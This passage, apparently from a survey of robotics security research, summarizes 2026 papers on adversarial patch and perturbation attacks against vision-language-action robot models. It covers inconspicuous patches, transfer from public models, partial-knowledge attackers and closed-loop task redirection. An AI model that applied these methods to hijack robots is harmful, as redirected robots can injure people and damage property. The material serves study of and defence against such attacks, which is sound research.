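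*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses this kind of limit and also makes the patch look natural, because the patch is meant to avoid suspicion, not to be invisible. It tests attackers who have the model's gradients and attackers who see only the robot's planned actions. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), the attacker designs a patch on a publicly accessible model and transfers it to unseen tasks. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) restricts the attacker's knowledge by letting them use only the first part of the robot's run.

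*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) tests patch attacks and L-infinity-bounded attacks, both with white-box access. The L-infinity version adds the same perturbation to the whole camera image each time the model chooses an action. Outside a simulation, the attacker would need a way to alter images between the camera and the model. Someone with that much access to a robot's software might be able to change its commands directly, without fooling the model.
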